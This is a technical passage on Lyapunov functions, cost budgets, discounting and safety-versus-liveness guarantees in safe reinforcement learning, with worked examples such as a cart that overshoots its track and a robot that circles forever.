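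The proof counts steps. At each step, the expected value of V falls by at least ε times the probability that the run has not yet reached the target set. V starts at V(x₀) and can't go below 0, so these probabilities add up to at most V(x₀)/ε. Their sum is the expected number of steps before the run reaches the set. A run that had a positive chance of never arriving would make this number infinite, so every run arrives with probability 1, and by the first condition it stays. (The same substitution argument bounded collisions in the previous section. Here the "cost" is 1 for each step outside the target set.)

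In the example, the target set is |x| ≤ 0.5 and the state space is |x| ≤ 2. From the edge of the target set, the system can move at most to 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so it cannot leave. Outside the set, V falls by at least 0.047 per step on average. From x = 2, where V = 4, the expected number of steps to reach the target set is therefore at most 4/0.047, or about 85. The true number is about 14, so the bound holds but is loose. By Markov's inequality, the chance of needing 850 steps or more is at most 10%.

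The ranking condition and the supermartingale bound give different guarantees. A ranking supermartingale guarantees that the system arrives, but on its own it allows wide detours within the state space along the way. The theorem also assumes that the system cannot leave the state space, which someone has to check separately on a real machine.

Lechner and colleagues tested their method on two noisy systems controlled by neural-network policies. One was an inverted pendulum, which has to balance upright. For each system they found a V that passed a formal check, after 176 seconds for the pendulum and 559 for the other system. Both systems have only two state variables, and the computation the check requires grows exponentially with that number.

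### Switching among controllers that all lower V

Perkins and Barto gave their agent only actions that lower the Lyapunov function V. Each action runs one of several controllers for one second, and the agent learns which controller to use in each state.

Their main example is a pendulum that hangs down and has to swing up and balance. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to build up energy by swinging it back and forth. In their units, the pendulum's energy is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Once the energy is exactly 2, the motor can switch off, and the pendulum swings up on its own. V is therefore 2 minus the energy.

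Perkins and Barto designed two controllers that push in the direction of motion, one with twice the torque of the other. Near certain positions, both use half their usual torque so that the pendulum does not get stuck where torque and gravity balance. They proved that running either controller for one second raises the energy by at least a fixed amount, wherever the pendulum is. So whichever controllers the agent chooses, the pendulum must reach energy 2 within a limited time. The energy also never exceeds 2, which prevents dangerously fast motion.

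They compared this agent with three others that had less and less of the Lyapunov design built in. Each agent learned in 25 separate runs of 20,000 trials. After every learning trial they ran a test trial without exploration, and stopped any trial that reached 900 steps. "Early" in the table means the first ten test trials of a run.

| What the agent can use | Early trials that reach the goal | Mean time, early trials | Mean time, last 1,000 trials | Longest trial |
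|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Only constant torque in either direction | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant torque plus a balancing controller, without the switch-off at energy 2 | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Timed out |

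The first agent, the only one required to lower V at every step, was also the only one to reach the goal in every trial. The second agent had the same two controllers available, but this did not guarantee that it would reach the goal, because it did not have to use them. For example, it could keep choosing constant torque in one direction, which sends the pendulum round a cycle that never reaches the goal.

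The guarantee made the first agent slower, though. By the end of training, it was the slowest of the four, about 12% slower than the last. The fastest way to build up energy involves briefly pushing against the motion, so that the pendulum turns round sooner and spends more time moving fast. That push lowers the energy, which the condition on V forbids.

A simulated robot arm with three joints gave a similar result. The cost measured both distance from the goal position and motor effort. The agent that had to lower V ended with a mean cost of 320 per test trial, against 284 for an agent without that restriction. In the worst test trial, the restricted agent had a cost of 2,412 and the unrestricted one 244,510. Perkins and Barto did not set or prove a cost limit. The restricted agent's worst cost stayed low because its arm always reached the goal within 11 seconds, which left little time for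 costs to build up.

Their experiment with a noisy pendulum shows how little a guarantee with probability 1 can mean. The noise is Gaussian, so an arbitrarily large disturbance is always possible. No controller can keep the pendulum upright forever, and under every controller it returns to the upright region again and again with probability 1. Two agents therefore had the same guarantee, but in the first test trial, the one with controllers designed to bring the pendulum back spent 468 of 999 seconds away from upright, while the one with only simple torques spent 922.

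### Learning the dynamics without leaving the region

To prove that their controllers lower V, Perkins and Barto had to know how the pendulum and the arm move. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a rough model, for example one with the wrong mass, and correct it from measurements. They need V, an initial policy that works in a small region around the target, and a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change from one state to the next. The system itself has no random noise, although the measurements do. Each round of their algorithm has five steps:

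1. *Model the dynamics.* A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts the next state for each state and action and attaches a standard deviation σ to the prediction. σ is small near past measurements and large far from them. The theory assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within βσ of the prediction for all states and actions at once, where β is a suitable multiplier.
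2. *Bound the next V.* V changes by at most L_V for each unit of distance between states. The true next value of V is therefore at most its value at the predicted state plus L_V × βσ.
3. *Check a grid.* The computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks grid points and demands a margin. No state is further than τ from a grid point, so a large enough drop at the grid points implies a drop everywhere between them.
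4. *Find the certified region.* This is the largest level set in which every grid point passes under the current policy.
5. *Measure where it is safe.* Among the states and actions for which the bound on the next V is still within the level set, the algorithm picks the one with the most uncertain outcome, tries it, and adds the result to the model.

For example, suppose that V = 5 at a grid point, V = 4.2 at the predicted next state, L_V = 2 and βσ = 0.15. The next value of V is then at most 4.2 + 2 × 0.15 = 4.5. If the dynamics and the policy change by at most 1.5 and 3 per unit, respectively, and τ is 0.01, then V at the next state can differ between a grid point and its surroundings by at most 2 × 1.5 × (3 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.12, and V at the present state by at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The margin is the sum, 0.14, and the point passes because 4.5 is below 5 − 0.14 = 4.86. With βσ = 0.4, the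 bound on the next value would be 5.0, and the point would fail even though it might well be safe, because the algorithm does not have enough data there yet.

The region grows because new measurements make σ smaller, which lets more grid points pass. The algorithm can then certify a larger level set and collect data in it. The exploratory action in step 5 can raise V as long as the next state is inside the level set, because the current policy brings the system back from there.

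The check can't succeed close to the target, where V is below 0.14, because the next value of V would have to be negative to pass. For this region, Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on their assumption that the initial policy is stable around the target.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and no exploratory action takes the system out of it. Under further assumptions, the algorithm eventually explores as much as a competitor that starts from the same safe set and is given the next value of V almost exactly. The exploration result holds only for an idealised version of the algorithm, which has to solve an intractable optimisation problem. The practical version keeps only the safety guarantee.

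The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to keep it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. The rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, and the policy based on it worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably, and the new policy, a small neural network, performed much better. The pendulum never fell while the algorithm was learning. The algorithm used the policy's estimated future cost as V, which works only under certain conditions.

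The guarantee in this experiment, however, is weaker than the theorem's. The theory requires very conservative values of β, and Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 so that the algorithm could learn from less data. They acknowledge that V then decreases with high probability in each state separately, but no longer in all states jointly. The theorem needs the decrease to hold in all of them, because a single failure inside the level set can let the system leave it. The certified region did lie within the true one, but this was observed in only one pendulum simulation.

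The algorithm also tries to minimise a cost that penalises distance from the upright position and motor effort, but it sets no upper limit on that cost. The only constraint in the optimisation is that V must decrease, so a policy that wastes a great deal of effort counts as safe if it keeps the pendulum in the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention earlier work on constraints that hold in expectation, which they treat as a different kind of guarantee.

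The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points along each dimension, a pendulum with an angle and a speed needs 10,000 points. Perkins and Barto's robot arm, with three angles and three speeds, would need a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest making the grid finer only where necessary.

### Why V is hard to find

Both methods assume that someone already has a V. Even for a simple stable system, the obvious guess can fail. Let the state be a pair (y, z) that moves to (0.5y + z, 0.5z) at each step. Every run converges to (0, 0), and a run from (0, 1) goes to (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.125). The squared distance from (0, 0) rises from 1 to 1.25 on the first step, so it isn't a valid V. But y² + 4z² is valid, and along the same run it falls from 4 to 2, 1.25 and 0.625. A failed guess therefore doesn't prove that the system is unstable, because the designer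 may have picked the wrong function.

*Converse theorems* guarantee that a suitable V exists for large classes of stable systems. One construction adds up the squared distances from the target along the whole run from x:

V(x) = |x₀|² + |x₁|² + |x₂|² + …, with x₀ = x.

If runs converge fast enough, the sum V(x) is finite. Moving one step ahead removes the first term, so V(x′) = V(x) − |x|², and V strictly decreases everywhere except at the target. For the pair (y, z), the sum is about 1.33y² + 1.78yz + 4.30z². We can find this formula because the system is linear, and linear systems have a standard method for it. Most nonlinear systems have no such formula, and computing V from its definition requires following every run to the end, which a Lyapunov function is meant to avoid.

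Alfarano and colleagues point out that the converse theorems don't show how to find V, and that more than 130 years after Lyapunov, systematic methods cover only a few special cases. For a mechanical system, the physical energy is a good first guess. For systems whose equations are polynomials, software can search for a V that is a sum of squared polynomials. This search takes a lot of computing and stops working beyond a few variables, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial V.

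In 2024, Alfarano and colleagues tried to guess V with a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models. They needed many examples of systems with a known V, so they picked a random V first and then built a system around it. They combined motion that lowers V with motion along the surfaces where V is constant, so V can't rise in such a system. The transformer received the equations as a string of symbols and learned to write out the formula for V.

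After they added 300 examples of a related, easier problem to the million training examples, the network found a V for 84% of a set of small polynomial systems that the older software could solve. They gave 25 master's students in mathematics three problems each from this set, with 30 minutes to solve them, and the students solved 9% of the 75 problems. On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, the network found a V in 10.1% of cases, and the best earlier method they tested found one in 2.1%. These low percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the random systems are stable and have a V to find.

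A wrong guess does little harm because a separate program checks each formula before anyone relies on it, and checking a formula is much easier than finding one. But for systems that aren't polynomial, the check covers only a chosen region around the target, and the largest systems had five equations. The network also needs the system's exact equations with the policy already built in. A reinforcement learning agent often doesn't have these equations, and each policy update may invalidate the old V.

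Researchers in reinforcement learning therefore often train a neural network alongside the policy to serve as V. In their 2026 review, Kushwaha and Biron still list the validity of such approximate certificates as an open problem, and they name large numbers of state variables as one of the main obstacles to using them.

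## Can a policy have one guarantee and lack the other?

Yes, a system can converge to its target but break a limit on the way, and a policy can meet its cost budget while the system diverges or circles forever. Three small systems show this. They contain no randomness, so their failures don't come from averaging over good and bad runs. Such averaging is a separate weakness of cost budgets. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness by checking each action against a threshold before the agent executes it.

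### A stable system that leaves its track

Suppose a cart's state is (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is its position in metres from the centre of its track and x₂ is a push that halves at every step. Each step moves the state to (0.5x₁ + 4x₂, 0.5x₂). The track ends 3 metres from the centre on either side, and the constraint cost is 1 whenever |x₁| > 3. The cart starts at the centre with x₂ = 1.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | V | Constraint cost |
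|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 48.74 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 47.74 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 31.49 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 15.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0625 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.03125 | 2.41 | 0 |

Here V = (4/3)x₁² + (64/9)x₁x₂ + 48.74x₂², the sum of the squared distances from (0, 0) along the rest of the run. V falls by x₁² + x₂² at every step, so the system converges to (0, 0) from any state. But the cart is past the end of the track at steps 1 and 2, so the total cost is 2. With a budget of 1, this policy has no constraint Lyapunov function, because L(x₀) can't be lower than the total cost.

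V can fall while the cart moves away from the centre because V combines both coordinates. In the first step, x₂ halves, which lowers the last term of V by 36.6. The cart's move from 0 to 4 adds 35.6 to the other two terms, so V drops by 1. The level set that contains the start extends to |x₁| = 6.7, far beyond the track. A designer could look for a smaller level set that fits on the track, but the stability theorem doesn't require one.

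The theorem assumes that the equations hold throughout the level set, but a real cart would hit the end stop at step 1 and might never return to the centre as predicted. A limit not reflected in V can therefore invalidate the convergence proof as well as cause the policy to exceed its budget.

The same gap exists in the cart-pole task that Kushwaha and Biron use, which limits both the pole's angle and the cart's position along its track. Kushwaha and Biron express these limits as barrier functions, separately from the quadratic V they suggest for balancing the pole. A proof that V decreases doesn't by itself show that the cart stays on the track.

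A linear system like this one converges if all the eigenvalues of its matrix are below 1 in absolute value. Both are 0.5 here, and they would still be 0.5 if the 4 in the equations were 400, but the cart would then travel 400 metres before coming back. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that such temporary growth can occur with *non-normal* matrices, which lack a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. The growth can be arbitrarily large even when every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019) gives algorithms for computing the Kreiss constant, which measures this growth. The constant is 1 for every stable normal matrix and has no upper limit for stable non-normal matrices.

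### A growing system that passes a 20-step test

Suppose the state is a single number x that starts at 1 and grows by 10% at each step, so x′ = 1.1x. The hazard is the region |x| ≥ 10, where the constraint cost is 1 per step. x is 6.7 after 20 steps and 9.85 after 24. It enters the hazard at step 25, when it reaches 10.8, and never leaves.

A policy incurs no constraint cost in a 20-step test. If the episode is defined to end at step 20, L = 0 along the whole run meets every condition for a constraint Lyapunov function, even with a budget of 0. But no stability Lyapunov function exists, because the system moves away from 0 whenever it starts anywhere else.

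This failure comes entirely from the finite horizon. Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends by a time-out, which makes sense if the task ends then, for example because someone switches the robot off. But if the time-out is only a convenience for training, the deployed system keeps running beyond the period the guarantee covers. A run covering steps 0 to 199 would have a cost of 175, and any run longer than 30 steps would exceed a budget of 5.

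A small budget on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of entering a hazard, but only until the episode ends. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove such a limit for any fixed episode length.

### What discounting does to a permanent violation

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, apply a discounted budget to endless runs, with the one-step condition L(x) ≥ d(x) + γE[L(x′)]. The growing system enters the hazard at step 25 and stays there, so its discounted cost is

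γ²⁵ + γ²⁶ + γ²⁷ + … = γ²⁵ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.72, which is within a budget of 1. With γ = 0.99 it is about 78.

Paternain and colleagues interpret a discounted total as the average undiscounted total over runs of random length. With γ = 0.9, a run has a 10% chance of ending after each step. It has a 7.2% chance of lasting until step 25, and if it does, it spends an average of 10 steps in the hazard. The discounted cost is the product of these two numbers, 0.72. The real system doesn't stop at random, so the discounted cost describes a much shorter run than the real one.

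A higher discount factor only delays the problem. The table shows the cost of the violation that starts at step 25 and the earliest step at which a permanent violation could start without exceeding a budget of 1.

| Discount factor γ | Cost of a permanent violation from step 25 | Earliest start that fits a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | Step 22 |
| 0.99 | 78 | Step 459 |
| 0.999 | 975 | Step 6,905 |

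With discounting, L doesn't have to decrease. Suppose γ = 0.9 and L is the policy's own constraint value function. L starts at 0.72 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step until it reaches 10 in the hazard. By step 4, when x is 1.46, L is 1.09. A run that started in that state would follow the same path from there but exceed the budget, because its hazard costs would be discounted over four fewer steps.

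The cost itself can also grow forever. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021) points out that a discounted total can be finite even if the cost per step increases without limit, as long as it grows slowly enough. In the growing system, let the constraint cost be |x| and γ = 0.9. Then L(x) = 100|x| satisfies the one-step condition exactly, because

|x| + 0.9 × 100 × 1.1|x| = 100|x|.

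This L is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, like a stability Lyapunov function. With a budget of 100, it certifies that the policy is within budget from x₀ = 1. But L rises by 10% at every step and the system diverges.

A discounted budget can guarantee safety for a limited time if it is small enough. Without randomness, a violation at or before step T adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so keeping that cost below γᵀ rules it out. For γ = 0.9 and T = 25, the budget has to be below about 0.072 instead of 1. Paternain and colleagues prove that a random system stays safe up to step T with probability at least 1 − δ if the expected discounted cost of unsafe steps is at most γᵀδ. Both limits shrink towards 0 as T increases, so no positive budget guarantees safety for all future steps.

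Such a small budget may also be impossible to meet. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists by assuming that some policy is already much safer than the target. For 95% safety over 25 steps with γ = 0.9, that policy has to stay safe forever with probability about 99.96%. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, find the same trade-off between how safe a policy is and how long it stays safe for systems that cannot restart.

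In practice, the horizon and the discount factor often act together. *TraCeS* (2025) writes the budget as an infinite discounted sum, but notes that actual episodes stop at a finite horizon. A 20-step test of the growing system therefore records a discounted cost of 0 for any γ, even though the infinite sum is 78 at γ = 0.99.

### Average cost catches the growing system but misses the cart

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) argues that discounted cost limits encourage algorithms to find policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. It instead limits the average cost per step over an endless run. The paper adds that raising γ in an existing algorithm isn't a good substitute, because the bounds that discounted methods use to control each policy update stop being useful as γ approaches 1.

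Applying each way of adding up costs to the cart and the growing system gives very different results:

| How the constraint cost is added up | Cart | Growing system |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the first 20 steps | 2 | 0 |
| Total over an endless run | 2 | Infinite |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.72 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 1.97 | 78 |
| Long-run average per step | 0 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 1, the cart exceeds the budget and the growing system stays within it, even though only the cart's system is stable. The long-run average reverses this result. It detects the growing system's permanent violation but gives the cart a cost of 0, because two bad steps add nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make this objection to undiscounted formulations that assume the system has already settled into its long-run behaviour, since these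 ignore what happens before then. That early period matters for the cart because it can fall off its track only once.

Both systems exceed a budget of 1 under two of the measures, the discounted total with γ = 0.99 and the undiscounted total over an endless run. The discounted total would still stay within budget if a permanent violation started at step 459 or later. The undiscounted total would exceed the budget in that case, but it is the hardest measure to use because it is infinite for any policy that keeps incurring costs, even for a robot that scrapes a wall only once a year.

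### A robot that circles forever at no cost

Even over an endless run, a policy can keep its total constraint cost within budget and never reach its goal. Suppose a robot moves clockwise around a square of four empty cells, with no time-out. As with the grid robot that circled until its time-out, L = 0 satisfies the one-step condition, so the policy meets any budget, including 0, for as long as the robot runs.

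The robot never settles in any cell, so no stability Lyapunov function can certify that it does. Such a function V would have to decrease on each of the four moves and still return to its original value when the robot gets back to the first cell, which is impossible. The four cells form a forward-invariant set, so the policy has half of the stability guarantee, but it doesn't make the robot converge to a target.

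A reward for reaching the goal normally provides this pull, but the safety requirement can outweigh it. Paternain and colleagues warn about methods that add a bonus to the reward for each step in the safe set. If the bonus is too large, the resulting policy may be safe only because it doesn't achieve the goal. Circling isn't always a failure, though. A security robot on patrol should keep moving around the building, so a proof that it converges to a single point would show that it stops patrolling.

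### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish more generally between safety and liveness. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. A *safety* property requires that bad things never happen, and a *liveness* property requires that good things eventually happen. Staying on the track is a safety property, and approaching its centre is a liveness property. The cart approaches the centre but doesn't stay on the track, while the circling robot avoids every obstacle but never reaches its goal.

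Ames and colleagues classify forward invariance as safety and convergence to an equilibrium as liveness. They argue that control theorists have paid much less attention to safety than to liveness, and have used Lyapunov functions mainly to study liveness. In their terminology, a system is safe only with respect to a particular set, so "safe" is ambiguous unless the designer names the set. The cart is safe with respect to the level set of V, which it never leaves, but not with respect to the track.

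A safety proof usually shows that every step preserves some condition, while a liveness proof finds a quantity that can't keep falling forever. The stability theorem has one proof of each kind, so V can support both conclusions or only one of them.

Testing also works differently for the two guarantees. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a liveness property as one that any finite record of a run can be extended to satisfy, so no finite test can disprove it. After 1,000 laps, the circling robot might still turn towards the goal on the next move, and only someone who knows its policy can rule this out. A safety violation is visible as soon as it happens, and nothing later can undo it. But a test without violations doesn't prove safety. For example, the growing system is unsafe but has no violations in its first 25 steps.

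Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The robot reaches the goal within 100 steps" is false if 100 steps pass without success, so a finite test can disprove it. This makes a proof with a time limit more useful to an engineer than a proof of eventual convergence.

Some barrier functions also provide a limited form of convergence. Ames and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, their barrier condition brings a system back if noise or modelling errors push it out of the safe set. The discrete-time condition is h(x′) ≤ (1 − η)h(x). Outside the safe set h is positive, so with η = 0.1 it must shrink by at least 10% at each step. The system therefore approaches the safe set, but it may still circle forever once inside.

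A budget on expected cost doesn't fit into either category. Tripakis defines a property as a set of runs, so each run either has the property or lacks it. A limit of 5 collisions on average applies to all the runs a policy might produce, taken together, so no single run can meet or break it. A limit of 5 collisions in every run is a safety property, which the sixth collision breaks. The two requirements coincide when the system and the policy have no randomness, as in the three examples. They also coincide for a budget of 0, apart from runs with probability zero, because a cost that is never negative can average 0 only if every other run has zero cost.

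## Under what conditions does one function give both guarantees?

One function gives both guarantees if every step outside the target lowers it by at least the constraint cost plus some extra amount. The decrease that matches the cost keeps the policy within budget, and the extra decrease moves the system towards the target. Both results follow from a single theorem about Markov chains, which also shows when a function built for one guarantee also gives the other.

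### One inequality for cost and convergence

Probabilists call it the *comparison theorem*, and Meyn and Tweedie (1993) include it in *f-Ergodicity and f-Regularity*, a chapter of their textbook on Markov chains. Let W, f and s be non-negative functions of the state, and suppose that in every state

E[W(x′)] ≤ W(x) − f(x) + s(x).

Here f(x) is the amount by which W has to fall on average, and s(x) is an allowance that lets it fall by less, or even rise. Rearranging gives

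f(x) ≤ W(x) − E[W(x′)] + s(x).

Now add this up over the first n steps of a run. Each intermediate value of W appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the values at the start and at the end remain. The end value is never negative, and dropping it leaves

expected sum of f ≤ W(x) + expected sum of s.

The run may also stop at a random moment, such as its first arrival in some set, as long as the run so far determines whether that moment has come. *Markov Models* (2007), an appendix to a textbook on network control, proves this version with a supermartingale. Different choices of f and s give results that look unrelated at first:

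| Choice of f and s | Where the sum stops | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| f = d, s = 0 | At the end of the run, or never | The expected total constraint cost is at most W(x) |
| f = 1 everywhere, s = b in a set S and 0 outside it | At the first return to S | The expected number of steps until the return is at most W(x) + b |
| f = d, s = a constant c | After n steps | The expected average cost per step is at most c + W(x)/n |

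The first row is the bound for a constraint Lyapunov function. In the second row, W must fall by at least 1 per step outside S and can rise by up to b − 1 inside it. A run that starts in S uses the allowance b only at step 0 before it returns to S. The third row leads to Glynn and Zeevi's bound on the long-run average.

To get both guarantees, combine the first two rows. Let f be d + ε outside a target set, for some fixed ε > 0, and let s be 0 there. Up to the moment of arrival, the theorem gives

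expected constraint cost + ε × expected number of steps ≤ W(x).

The expected number of steps to reach the target set is therefore finite, so the system reaches it with probability 1. If the system cannot leave that set and incurs no constraint cost inside it, W(x₀) also bounds the total constraint cost over an infinite run.

This common origin makes the shared name defensible. Glynn and Zeevi point out that Meyn and Tweedie already call the function in such an inequality a Lyapunov function. Chow and colleagues' L is the case f = d and s = 0, so their use of the name follows what was then a 25-year-old practice in probability theory. But a Lyapunov function in this sense doesn't necessarily guarantee convergence, because convergence depends on f, and f = d is 0 in every empty cell of the grid.

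### From stability to a budget

A stability Lyapunov function V can bound the constraint cost if it falls fast enough wherever there is a cost. Suppose that for some number k > 0,

V(x) − E[V(x′)] ≥ k d(x) in every state.

Dividing by k shows that L = V/k satisfies the one-step condition for a constraint Lyapunov function. The policy is then within budget if V(x₀)/k ≤ d₀.

In the example of the cart that overshoots the end of its track, V falls by x₁² + x₂² at every step. The constraint cost is 1 where |x₁| > 3, and V falls by more than 9 there. So k = 9 works, and V/9 is a valid constraint Lyapunov function. At the start it equals 48.74/9 = 5.42, while the true cost is 2. V/9 therefore certifies a budget of 6 but not a budget of 2, even though the policy meets both.

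The gap has two sources. V/9 falls by 3.59 over the two steps that the cart spends past the end of the track, but the total cost of those steps is only 2. V/9 also falls by 1.83 over the other steps, which have no cost. A larger k would tighten the bound, but 9 is the largest that works because V falls by barely more than 9 when the cart is just past the end.

A better function is D + 0.01V, where D(x) is the number of steps that the cart will spend past the end of the track, starting from x. The V term is needed because D is 0 throughout a region around the centre, so D alone isn't a stability Lyapunov function. The sum is positive everywhere except at the target, and each step lowers it by d(x) + 0.01(x₁² + x₂²). It starts at 2.49, so it certifies both convergence and a budget of 2.5.

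The same sum works for any policy that has an undiscounted L with L(x₀) < d₀ and a V that falls in expectation. The multiple of V can be at most (d₀ − L(x₀))/V(x₀), so that it fits into the unused budget. Forming the sum is the easy part, since someone has to find L and V first. The sum also can't certify a budget of exactly 2 for the cart. A function that gives both guarantees has to fall by at least 1 at each of the two costly steps and by some positive amount at step 0, which has no constraint cost, so it must start above 2.

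Some stable systems have no k. This happens when the target itself has a constraint cost, because the system keeps incurring that cost forever. It can also happen when convergence is slow. For example, the system x′ = x − x³ converges to 0 from x = 0.1, and V(x) = |x| falls by |x|³ at each step. If the constraint cost is |x|³, the total over an endless run is exactly 0.1, but if the cost is x², the total is infinite, even though the cost also shrinks to 0. This total grows so slowly that it takes about 1.1 million steps to use up a budget of 5. So a proof of convergence alone doesn't guarantee that any finite budget is enough.

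### From stability to a limit on the state

If the constraint is a limit on the state, V can guarantee that the system never breaks it, provided that one of V's level sets lies inside the limit. By forward invariance, a run that starts in this level set never leaves it, so its constraint cost is 0 at every step. The run also converges, so V alone gives both guarantees.

For the cart, the level set V ≤ 9.66 fits on the track. The start (0, 1) lies outside it, since V is 48.74 there. No other choice of V could bring this start inside a suitable level set, because the cart leaves the track from there.

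The method can also reject safe starts. If the cart starts at the centre with a push of x₂, it moves at most 4x₂ away, so any push up to 0.75 keeps it on the track. The level set V ≤ 9.66 includes only pushes up to 0.44. A V chosen to fit the track includes more of them. For example, x₁² + 30x₂² also falls at every step except at the target, and the level set where it is at most 9 fits on the track and includes pushes up to 0.54.

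This second function gives a much looser bound for the budget. In some states past the end of the track it falls by only about 1.21, so the best k is 1.21 and the bound from (0, 1) is 30/1.21 = 24.8 instead of 5.42. A designer therefore has to decide which guarantee matters before choosing V. The level set should follow the shape of the limit if the limit is strict, and the decrease in V should follow the constraint cost if occasional violations are acceptable.

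With noise, a level set inside the limit no longer rules out violations, and the supermartingale bound V(x₀)/c only limits their probability.

### From a budget to stability

In the other direction, the constraint value function D is the natural candidate for V. Without discounting or noise, D(x) = d(x) + D(x′), so

D(x′) = D(x) − d(x).

If d is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and D is finite, then D is also 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step that starts away from the target. The cart's V is an example, since it is the constraint value function for the cost x₁² + x₂². If D is also continuous and has a closed and bounded level set, the stability theorem applies on that set.

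The theorem's conclusion can fail without its condition on level sets. Take the system x′ = 1.1x with the cost d(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), which is positive everywhere except at 0 but approaches 0 as x grows. Starting from x = 1, the system diverges, yet the total cost over an endless run is about 4.37, within a budget of 5, and D falls at every step. The theorem doesn't apply because the level sets that contain the run extend to infinity.

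A cost that stays above some fixed amount outside every small region around the target avoids this problem. An endless run with a finite total can then spend only finitely many steps outside any such region, so it must converge. *Markov Models* gives a similar result for noisy systems. If the cost is at least 1 outside some finite set of states, and its expected total between visits to a state is finite, the chain keeps returning and settles into a long-run distribution with a finite average cost. (The theorem assumes that the chain can reach some fixed state from everywhere.)

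A cost that is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere doesn't give both guarantees. The constraint value function D is then 0 in every state from which the policy avoids all hazards, whether the system approaches the target, circles or drifts away. Most safety budgets apply to counts of collisions or limit violations, so their constraint value functions usually don't show whether the system converges.

A designer can fix this by adding a small cost to every step outside the target. Chow and colleagues' auxiliary cost ε does something similar for the baseline policy. When ε is the same in every state, L is the expected number of collisions plus ε times the expected number of steps, and it falls by at least ε per step on average under the baseline policy. But their one-step check requires only L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x′)], so L need not fall under a new policy. If the robot at the junction could stand still,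 the check would allow it to stay there forever, with L constant at 0.5.

The stricter check L(x) ≥ d(x) + η + E[L(x′)], with η between 0 and ε, would rule this out. At the junction, where ε = 0.125, let η = 0.05. The robot then has to reach the goal within 0.5/0.05 = 10 steps on average, even if standing still is an option. The condition on the probability p of taking the short corridor becomes

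0.5 ≥ 0.05 + 0.375(1 − p) + 1.125p,

so the largest p drops from 1/6 to 1/10. The guarantee of arrival uses up slack that the robot could otherwise have spent on the shortcut. Chow and colleagues don't need it, because they assume that every run ends.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor, D(x) = d(x) + γD(x′), and the value at the next step is

D(x′) = (D(x) − d(x)) / γ.

This is lower than D(x) only where

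d(x) > (1 − γ)D(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present and future costs, with weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which sum to 1. D therefore falls where the present cost is above this average and rises where it is below.

The growing system x′ = 1.1x, whose discounted L rose at every step, fails this test. If d(x) = x² and γ = 0.8, then D(x) = 31.25x², because x² + 0.8 × 31.25 × 1.21x² = 31.25x². So (1 − γ)D(x) is 6.25x², more than six times the current cost, and D rises by 21% at every step.

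de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain what a discounted value function does certify for a linear system with a quadratic cost. It is a Lyapunov function for a slower system, in which every step is multiplied by √γ. In the example, √0.8 × 1.1 = 0.98, so the slower system converges although the real one doesn't. With γ = 0.8, a finite D is compatible with growth of up to 11.8% per step.

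The value function can also fail to certify a stable system. For the cart with the cost x₁² + x₂² and γ = 0.9, D rises from 39.2 at the start to 42.4 at the next step, because the present cost is 1 and the next one is 16.25. With γ = 0.99, D falls at every step. So a rising D means that D can't serve as V, but it doesn't prove instability.

Choosing the best policy for a discounted cost doesn't guarantee stability either. De Brusse and colleagues give an example with two state variables and a cost that includes both the distance from the target and the control effort. The system would converge without any control, because its matrix has eigenvalues of 0.97 and −0.97. But the optimal controller makes it unstable when the discount factor γ is between 0.02 and 0.12. Later costs then have so little weight that the optimal controller reduces the immediate cost even though this makes the state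 grow over time.

In this example, the condition d(x) > (1 − γ)D(x) is stricter than stability requires. It holds in every state only for γ of 0.97 or more, while the controlled system is stable for every γ above 0.12. De Brusse and colleagues prove a weaker sufficient condition that covers every γ from 0.30 upwards. They also show that the system is stable exactly when adding a suitable quadratic term to γD gives a Lyapunov function. Their proof obtains this term by subtracting γD from an existing Lyapunov function, so it gives no easier way to find one. When γ must stay small, they design stable, nearly optimal controllers.

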